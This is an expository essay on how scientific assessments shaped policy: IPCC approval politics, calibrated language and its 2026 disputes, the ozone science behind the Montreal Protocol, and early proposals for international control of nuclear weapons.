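Approval sessions are political because different true statements suit different countries. Small island states want the summary to stress the danger of rising seas, while oil exporters want it to stress uncertainty and gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries want it to emphasize past emissions, most of which came from rich countries, while rich countries want it to emphasize future emissions. According to a British diplomat, the 1990 session at Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates crowded onto the podium shouting at one another. In 2014, the draft summary on mitigation included several figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. Governments removed them from the summary, but they stayed in the full report. Agrawala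 suggested letting a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest, but the panel still works by consensus.

### Calibrated language

Authors from many disciplines need to mean the same thing by "likely". The panel therefore gives such words fixed meanings on two scales, which De Pryck and Hulme (2022) reproduce in *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a collection of studies of how the panel works. The likelihood scale matches terms to probabilities. Its main terms are these:

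| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The probability ranges for these terms overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. In 2021, for instance, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C and very likely between 2 and 5 °C, a wider range that has a better chance of containing the true value.

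The other scale expresses confidence in a finding, in five steps from very low to very high. Authors first judge how much good evidence there is and then how well it agrees. A finding with plentiful, consistent evidence gets high confidence, and one with thin or conflicting evidence gets low confidence. Readers who take "low confidence" to mean "improbable" have therefore misread it. Authors are supposed to add a likelihood only when they can put a probability on the outcome. Readers can misunderstand the likelihood terms too. When David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from the panel's reports, they gave "very likely" a much lower probability than the panel intended.

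### The 1992 convention and the case for state membership

The physical science report of the first assessment, published in 1990, concluded that if emissions continued unchecked, the climate would probably warm faster over the coming century than in any period of the past 10,000 years. The UN General Assembly then set up a committee to negotiate a treaty. More than 150 states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They promised to work towards stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". They did not define "dangerous", and they set no binding targets or timetables because the United States refused to accept them.

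Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations until 1993, gave the strongest testimony for having states as members. He told Agrawala that many officials had learned about the problem because the panel was intergovernmental, which made them readier to negotiate, and that without the IPCC there would "definitely not" have been a convention. The working group on responses had also drafted possible elements of a treaty, which gave the negotiators a starting point. Agrawala trusts Ripert because he was a diplomat with no scientific stake in the panel, although Ripert had chaired the IPCC's committee on developing countries.

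The scientific content may have mattered as much as the membership. A historian of the negotiations, cited by the American Institute of Physics, credits much of the success to the strength of the 1990 science report, which undercut attempts to use uncertainty as a reason for delay. An independent panel might have written the same report, but it would have had more trouble getting officials from a hundred countries to read it.

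Some governments did not trust the panel at first, even though states were its members. Bolin argued that developing countries would not believe an assessment unless their own scientists and policymakers had taken part. Yet only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first session. The number rose to 48 by 1990 and 98 by 1995. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the early panel enough to want the treaty talks moved to the General Assembly, where every state had a seat. The move separated the science from the negotiations. Skodvin suggests that the working group on responses had until then kept policy disputes out of the other two groups by giving governments a place to argue about policy.

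Involving governments and reviewing everything repeatedly also makes the panel slow. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who succeeded Ripert, complained that the panel had a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome" because it had helped bring the convention to life but would not feed it. He had been counting on an April workshop, but the IPCC had postponed it to October, after his next meeting. The panel responded with technical papers, which staff could prepare in about six months. These papers drew only on reports that governments had already approved, so they needed no new line-by-line approval session.

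### Two disputes over the 1995 report

The most quoted statement in the second assessment, approved in Madrid in November 1995, was "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" on climate. Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates had resisted this wording. After the session, Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter that supported the statement, revised the chapter to address late comments and match the summary, removing a concluding section and some sentences that stressed doubt.

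In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the panel in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review, and the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, made similar charges. Santer and his co-authors answered that the rules obliged them to respond to comments and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, himself an IPCC author, examined the affair in 2001 and found no breach of the rules, but they thought the rules were vague about how a review ends. The dispute arose partly from the panel's design. If governments approve a summary while the chapters are still open to revision, an author who makes the two agree can appear to be fitting the science to the politics. Later assessments supported the disputed conclusion, and in 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal.

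The other dispute of 1995 began with economists, not governments. To estimate the damage from climate change, economists writing for the working group on responses had valued a death in a rich country at $1.5 million and one in a developing country at $150,000. In July 1995 the group's report failed to win approval, which had never happened before. Agrawala blames the authors' freedom to disregard critical reviewers. In this case the approval session served as a check on a contested value judgement that had passed expert review.

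### The Himalayan error and the review of 2010

The panel's 2007 volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner. The date had no sound scientific basis. It came from a report by the environmental group WWF that relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it was not corrected, a weakness Agrawala had described ten years earlier. Governments had never examined the claim line by line because it was in a regional chapter and not in the summary.

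After the panel acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro reported that August. It found the assessment process successful overall but said that the panel's management had not kept up with the size of the work. It recommended an executive committee that could act between plenary sessions, a policy on conflicts of interest, stronger review editors and clear rules for using sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also criticised the impacts report for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence. Governments adopted most of the recommendations over the next two years. Skodvin notes that the increasingly detailed rules such reforms produce protect the panel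 against charges of political influence but have also made its assessments slower and more complicated.

### Whether consensus makes the panel understate risk

The Himalayan claim overstated a danger, but several researchers argue that the panel more often understates danger. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists lean towards the less dramatic finding when they are unsure, because they value restraint and scepticism and are embarrassed by false alarms. Consensus among hundreds of authors could strengthen this habit, since a statement they will all sign tends to be cautious. The American Institute of Physics likewise describes the panel's first report as "lowest-common-denominator science".

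Sea level provides the best evidence that the panel's projections have been too cautious. The 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but that range left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because models could not represent them well. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) compared earlier projections with measurements and found that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, against a best estimate of 2. Global temperature, however, had risen about as fast as the panel had projected, which suggests that the panel had no general bias towards caution, since such a bias should have affected both projections.

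The temperature record also provides some evidence that the panel did not understate the risk. Its 1990 report predicted about 1 °C of further warming by 2025 if emissions continued unchecked. The American Institute of Physics says that this happened around 2017, but by then the world was about 1 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century and only about half a degree warmer than in 1990. The forecast was too high, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the report had assumed. Surveys from the early 1990s also provide evidence against understatement, since most climate scientists who answered them thought the future climate was even more uncertain than the panel's report indicated, at least as the media described it.

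The panel has since changed how it handles dangers that it cannot quantify. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise, then added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The evidence suggests that consensus reports have tended to play down poorly understood processes with severe consequences, but not that they understate risks in general. Line-by-line approval is probably not the main cause. Brysse and colleagues attribute the caution to scientists' own professional norms, so a panel of independent experts could have the same fault.

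### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed American agencies to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). According to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026), the government gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026 and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, so the United States is still a party in early December 2026.

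Leaving the IPCC is less formal. Any member of the UN or the WMO can take part, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal explains that a country leaves by no longer attending meetings, nominating authors or paying. The United States had already begun to do this. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988, and NASA ended its contract for the unit supporting the working group on mitigation. The US government paid nothing that year. Over the panel's history it had given about $67 million, or 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the European Union, the next largest direct contributor.

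American scientists have stayed involved. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions on the seventh assessment. Universities and other bodies nominated them, and an alliance of universities is raising money for their travel. As things stand, the US government, which did most to make the panel intergovernmental, will have no say in the wording of its next reports.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

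The remaining governments cannot agree when to publish the assessment. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires a regular review of collective progress on climate change, called the global stocktake. The second stocktake ends at a UN summit in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three volumes published by then, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. The panel has failed to settle the matter at six consecutive in-person sessions since 2024, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

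Authors have started work anyway. In 2025 the IPCC announced its first joint meeting of lead authors from all three working groups, to be held that December (IPCC, 2025). By the end of the Addis Ababa session, delegates had four schedules to consider. Bomzan (2026) describes them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, a non-governmental organisation sympathetic to a slower pace. The volumes would be delivered in May, July and September 2028 on the fastest schedule, while the slowest would finish in July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028, so only the physical science volume would be ready in time, even on the fastest schedule.

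Both camps say they are defending inclusion. In Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, said a very quick process would not be inclusive, because researchers in poorer countries need time to publish and to fit unpaid work around their jobs. India's representative thinks judging the reports only by their use at one summit is short-sighted. Supporters of the earlier date point out that major oil producers are among the most vocal advocates of delay, and Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, called the debate a "stalling tactic" for some countries. Russia's economy ministry said that framing the debate as a confrontation with oil producers deliberately misrepresented it.

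The countries that favor a slower schedule probably have different motives, and the division does not simply follow wealth. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia argued the panel could meet the 2028 date and still protect developing countries' participation, for instance by avoiding overlapping review periods. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

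The dispute has spread to other business. By March 2026 it was causing friction over matters as routine as progress reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside UN environmental talks. Governments also failed to agree on a budget at Addis Ababa, and in November authors warned of a funding shortage in an open letter, covered in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026). At a resumed online session on 4 December 2026, governments approved the 2027 budget and postponed the timetable decision to a meeting in Singapore in March. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, who called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

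According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session, the panel's chairman, Jim Skea, said in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a schedule before the end of 2026. Unless that deadline proves flexible, the postponement may leave governments to conduct the 2028 stocktake without at least one volume of the new assessment.

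## The ozone layer: from a 1974 paper to a binding treaty in 1987

The treaty that Mostafa Tolba hoped to repeat for climate began with a question about what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the atmosphere. Manufacturers liked these compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine because they neither burn nor poison people. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured one of them, CFC-11, over the Atlantic and found roughly as much in the air as industry had ever released, but he saw no hazard in it. Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to a gas that nothing seemed to remove. In 1973 he gave the problem to Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory.

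### The claim

Rain, sunlight and reactions with other gases quickly remove many pollutants from the lower atmosphere. CFCs barely dissolve in water, do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower air, and react with almost nothing, so they remain until winds carry them into the stratosphere, the layer between about 10 and 50 kilometres up that contains most of the world's ozone. Above about 25 kilometres, much of the ozone is below them and no longer shields them from short-wave ultraviolet light, which splits a chlorine atom off the molecule. Molina and Rowland estimated that a CFC molecule would last between 40 and 150 years.

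The free chlorine atom then starts a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, it takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2O₂, which doesn't use up the chlorine. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle about 100,000 times before it ends up in a stable compound that sinks and rains out. This is why less than a million tonnes of CFCs a year could significantly affect an ozone layer of some 3 billion tonnes.

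Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the cycle with rocket exhaust and volcanoes in mind, but Molina and Rowland had found a large and growing source of chlorine. They published in *Nature* in June 1974, and in September they estimated that emissions at the current rate would eventually remove 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone. By the usual rule of thumb, each 1 per cent of ozone lost lets through about 2 per cent more of the ultraviolet that damages skin. Waiting for proof would also be risky, since CFCs already in the lower air would keep rising into the stratosphere for decades after a ban.

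### An assessment programme built for aircraft

American scientists could test the claim quickly because an earlier dispute over supersonic airliners had led to research on the stratosphere. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that nitrogen oxides from a large fleet's exhaust could cut the ozone shield by about half. Congress had already stopped paying for the American airliner, mainly over cost and noise, but it funded a three-year study of the stratosphere, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program. The programme cost about $20 million and covered subjects ranging from engine emissions to skin cancer and economics. Agrawala lists it first among the assessments that gave the United States its unusual expertise.

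By the time it finished, around the end of 1974, computer models of ozone chemistry existed, laboratories were measuring the reactions, and researchers could switch from studying nitrogen to studying chlorine. This work, prompted by fears about aircraft, made it possible to check the better-founded fear about CFCs. Congress then gave the space agency NASA a continuing mandate to study the upper atmosphere. Measurements in 1977 sharply reduced estimates of the damage from aircraft nitrogen oxides and raised estimates of the damage from CFCs.

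### Estimates that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences assessed the claim that CFCs deplete ozone four times in eight years. Its central estimates were all for the eventual loss of ozone if emissions stayed roughly constant.

| Year | Eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7% | Models now included chlorine nitrate, which ties up chlorine |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A faster measured reaction meant more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
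| 1982 | 5 to 9% | Newer measurements meant less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Further revisions to reaction rates |

The predictions swung because of new laboratory measurements. Each model contained more than a hundred reactions, and remeasuring the rate of one could halve or double the predicted ozone loss. When chemists first added chlorine nitrate early in 1976, some estimates briefly fell to almost zero, and the academy delayed its report while they sorted this out. That September, the academy advised that some regulation would almost certainly prove necessary but recommended waiting up to two years for better data. This advice was easy to read two ways, and the *New York Times* reported that scientists backed curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

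Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, so producers could treat the danger as a hypothesis. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. It also looked for substitutes but stopped most of that work around 1980. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to cap production, makers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it, and for the next few years they could point to falling estimates of future ozone loss. The Reagan administration did not pursue the proposal.

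Government action did not follow the estimates closely. American agencies banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, based on the 7 per cent estimate, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community asked for only a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and a limit on production capacity. Sprays were easy to restrict because other propellants were cheap and American shoppers had already begun to avoid CFCs. When the estimate more than doubled in 1979, no country imposed comparable limits on refrigeration, foams or solvents.

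The falling estimates of ozone loss were also based on constant emissions, but world production began to grow again after the recession of the early 1980s. In 1984 Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy showed that ozone loss could accelerate once chlorine exceeded the nitrogen compounds that limit its effect. A small estimated loss at constant emissions therefore did not rule out a large loss if emissions grew.

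### From a research plan to the Vienna Convention

UNEP brought the question to other governments in March 1977, when experts from 32 countries met in Washington and agreed a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. The plan dealt with research and created the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, in which government agencies and international organisations, with industry taking part, compared findings and issued regular reviews. The committee had no power to propose controls, and its reviews competed with national assessments. Britain's 1979 assessment, for example, drew on much the same chemistry as the academy's but treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

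Negotiators began work on a treaty in January 1982, and for three years they disagreed about controls. The United States, after a change of leadership at the EPA, joined Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland in asking for a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity. Each side was proposing the policy it already had. A ban on aerosols would have cost the Americans little, and European producers had enough spare capacity to raise output considerably under their cap. In March 1985 the states settled for a convention without controls and asked UNEP to hold workshops and reopen talks on a protocol.

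Robert Watson, a British-born chemist who ran NASA's stratospheric research, was meanwhile organising a single assessment to replace the competing national ones. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, and the WMO, UNEP, the European Commission, a German ministry and three American agencies sponsored the work. The three-volume report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, appeared in January 1986. The scientists found that the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air had almost doubled in a decade, and projected about 9 per cent ozone loss by the later twenty-first century if emissions continued at 1980 rates. Some of the academy's figures were at least as alarming as this central estimate, but European and American officials were now working from the same assessment.

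### What negotiators knew about the ozone hole

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every October. The average for that month had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 1 millimetre thick at ordinary temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026). NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as suspect.

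No model had predicted such a loss of ozone over Antarctica. The known chlorine cycle works best at around 40 kilometres, where loose oxygen atoms are common, but most of the Antarctic loss was between 12 and 20 kilometres. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that clouds were responsible, while rival theories attributed the hole to rising air currents or the solar cycle. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, describes the mechanism as scientists now understand it. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in it. On the cloud particles, stable chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring, and the freed chlorine destroys ozone within weeks.

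| Date | Treaty talks | Antarctic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention | Farman's paper awaits publication |
| May 1985 | | The paper appears |
| August to October 1986 | | A first expedition, led by Solomon, finds signs of chlorine chemistry |
| December 1986 | Protocol talks open in Geneva | Three theories still compete |
| 16 September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol | A research aircraft flies into the hole and records chlorine monoxide rising where ozone falls |
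| 30 September 1987 | | The aircraft team announces its first results |
| March 1988 | | The Ozone Trends Panel attributes the hole mainly to human-made chlorine |

Proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole therefore came a few weeks too late for the Montreal negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because scientists could not yet explain it. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that it influenced them anyway, by making them readier to imagine a catastrophe and to accept precautionary limits. She is probably right that the hole changed the mood, since it was the first large ozone loss observed and far worse than anyone had forecast. But the protocol's limits do not look like a response to it, because delegates who thought CFCs were causing the hole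 would have had little reason to stop at a 50% cut.

### What states agreed in Montreal

Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, joined the talks in April 1987 and told delegates that they could no longer use scientific doubt to justify delay. He then met the heads of the main delegations in closed sessions and produced an unofficial text with dates and percentages, which governments could discuss without having proposed it. The Americans had first proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the Community had proposed a freeze. A meeting of modellers in Würzburg the same month helped to narrow the gap, because their models gave similar results for the same emissions.

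The protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. For halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out.

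Compliance depends on a weighted sum:

controlled use = Σ (production + imports − exports) × ozone depletion potential

A substance's ozone depletion potential is the damage a kilogram of it does to the ozone layer relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, has a potential of 0.8, so giving up 10 tonnes of it counts as giving up 8 tonnes of CFC-11. A country could make its cuts wherever they were cheapest, and scientists could supply the values without telling any industry what to give up.

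The 50 per cent cut was a political compromise. American analysts calculated at the time that emissions would have to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop CFC concentrations from rising. The provision for revising the limits was more important. From 1990, states had to review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels had reported. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten limits on substances already listed, and the change would bind all parties without further ratification.

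### Why governments agreed in 1987

Peter Haas credits the treaty to a network of experts, the kind of group he theorized about in his 1992 volume. His chapter on the banning of CFCs describes how atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in UNEP, the EPA and the State Department shaped the American position and won over DuPont. Their presence in those offices helps explain how the science came to be considered. It does less to explain the timing, since many of the same people had argued for controls since the 1970s, or the positions of Britain and France, which had capable atmospheric scientists but whose governments stayed close to the producers ICI and Atochem.

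Another explanation for the treaty is that it suited American industry. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted a limit on the growth of CFC use, and DuPont supported an international agreement. American producers feared regulation at home that would leave their European competitors unregulated, and DuPont had the research to develop substitutes. This explains why opposition weakened, but substitutes alone do not explain the treaty, because DuPont said it needed about five years to bring them to market and would not invest unless regulation made CFCs scarcer. The threat of regulation came from a lawsuit that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had filed in 1984 to make the EPA act under the Clean Air Act. As late as 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel reported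 that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

American leadership also mattered, and it served American interests. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett uses EPA estimates that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. By those estimates, the country would have gained even if it had made the cuts alone. Congress also threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not join. But the government had to be convinced that controls were in the country's interest. It had shown little enthusiasm for them in 1981, and in 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, was still reported to prefer hats and sunglasses to controls as protection from ultraviolet radiation.

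Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that authoritative assessment moved policy, whereas new research seldom did so directly because opponents could always find another paper or national report. In his account, Watson's assessment gave all sides a common statement that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone loss, and they then argued less about whether to act at all. Parson also credits American officials with using that moment to propose near-elimination of CFCs, which brought large cuts into the negotiations.

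His explanation fits the timing best. The negotiators agreed on no controls from 1982 to 1985, although the expert network was in place, the companies were the same and the interests were much the same. They agreed on controls within two years of the assessment. However, the ozone hole appeared in the same period and production was growing again, so the assessment was not the only change. An assessment is also not enough by itself. Climate had an international assessment at Villach in 1985, but no coalition of governments wanted a treaty. The most defensible reading is that the ozone assessment removed a reason for delay, and that American pressure and the prospect of substitutes determined how far states then went.

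### The panels that tightened the treaty

Governments set up the review panels in 1988 and 1989, before the protocol's deadline. Three remain: the Scientific Assessment Panel, which covers the atmosphere; the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which covers ultraviolet damage to health, crops and ecosystems; and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which covers which ozone-depleting chemicals industry can do without. Unlike the IPCC, the panels do not submit their summaries to governments for line-by-line approval. Scientists settle the text of the science report among themselves, and the science panel's co-chairs also bring new issues to the treaty's annual meetings, as WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains.

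Many members of the technology panel come from companies, although assessments usually exclude interested parties. The panel works through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration and foams. CFC producers had an incentive to call the chemicals irreplaceable, but engineers at the companies that used them often knew otherwise or could find out. In electronics, AT&T and Northern Telecom helped develop ways of cleaning circuit boards without CFC-113, and in some cases manufacturers found they could skip the cleaning. In 1989 the panel concluded that industry could eliminate at least 95 per cent of the controlled CFCs by 2000.

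Proof of what caused the ozone hole gave governments a reason to make deeper cuts, and the panel's findings on what was feasible gave them a specific answer to the objection that such cuts were impossible. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Parson thinks company experts took part partly because the committees helped them solve their own technical problems, so the panel created some of the options it assessed. The panel also gave industry a place to plead for exemptions. Its advice was more contentious on methyl bromide, a pesticide whose users had strong reasons to keep it and fewer ready substitutes.

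The London meeting also set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China and India had wanted this funding before they would join. An Executive Committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

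Experts from the technology panel still help delegates draft decisions, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The panels also check what governments report. In Kigali they presented measurements showing that the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' figures account for. Governments asked the science panel for more analysis but made sharing emissions data voluntary. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, and they reduced the reporting duties of two technology committees. In Bangkok that July, delegates had already discussed how to organise the expert bodies for a widening range of subjects, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

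### The expected recovery

Parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. In its 2022 assessment, the science panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies stay in place. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats those dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to the level before the hole appeared.

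Scientists met in Geneva in July 2026 to finish the next edition. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The new edition also examines how ozone would respond to stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere.

A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

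A gap in the treaty is a better reason to doubt the 2022 dates. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw materials for other chemicals, known as feedstocks. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now holding the recovery back. Feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay it by up to a decade, to the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

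## Nuclear weapons: arms control, fallout and nuclear winter

Governments could ban CFCs more easily because manufacturers had other chemicals to sell, but nuclear-armed states have accepted no substitute for their weapons. The results of scientists' warnings about nuclear dangers varied widely, depending on what governments would have had to give up. Warnings of an arms race led to an inspection agency much weaker than the one the scientists wanted. Warnings about radioactive fallout led to a standing UN committee and a partial test ban. Warnings that a nuclear war could chill the planet led to several one-off assessments in the 1980s, followed by almost two decades of neglect.

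### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote to the American secretary of war about what would follow once the world knew of the weapon. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had urged the government to study the bomb because he feared Germany would build one.

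In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) considered how the United States might stay safe by itself and found no lasting way to do so. They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because British, French and Soviet physicists already knew the basic science. Monopolizing uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would also fail, because a rival who felt outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later.

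The Franck Report argued that only an international agreement could protect the United States, so it judged the first use of the bomb by its effect on the chances of reaching one. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It argued that the United States had reason to wait even if no agreement was likely, because using the bomb would start an arms race and delay would lengthen the American lead. It conceded that other governments might already know of the project, in which case silence would cause mistrust and gain no time.

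Officials did not have to answer the Franck Report. They took scientific advice through a separate panel of four senior physicists, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes as the connection between the scientists and the policymakers. On 16 June 1945 that panel reported that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The public first read the Franck Report in 1946, in a censored version. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares that version with the original.

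### From international ownership to inspection

Franck and colleagues had outlined two kinds of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make a bomb, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could allow unlimited production and keep a record of every pound of uranium mined.

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy. Its technical advisers, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They first considered and rejected a system in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Because a reactor built for power also produces plutonium, inspectors would have to judge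 a government's intentions from equipment it was allowed to have. Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers offered "little hope" of security.

The advisers wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium. Nations could keep research and other less dangerous work. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be alerted and still have plants on theirs. Part of the scheme depended on "denaturing" nuclear fuel by mixing in isotopes that make it useless for weapons. This works for uranium, but later experience showed that plutonium from ordinary power reactors can still make a bomb.

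President Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch had added a requirement that violators be punished, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

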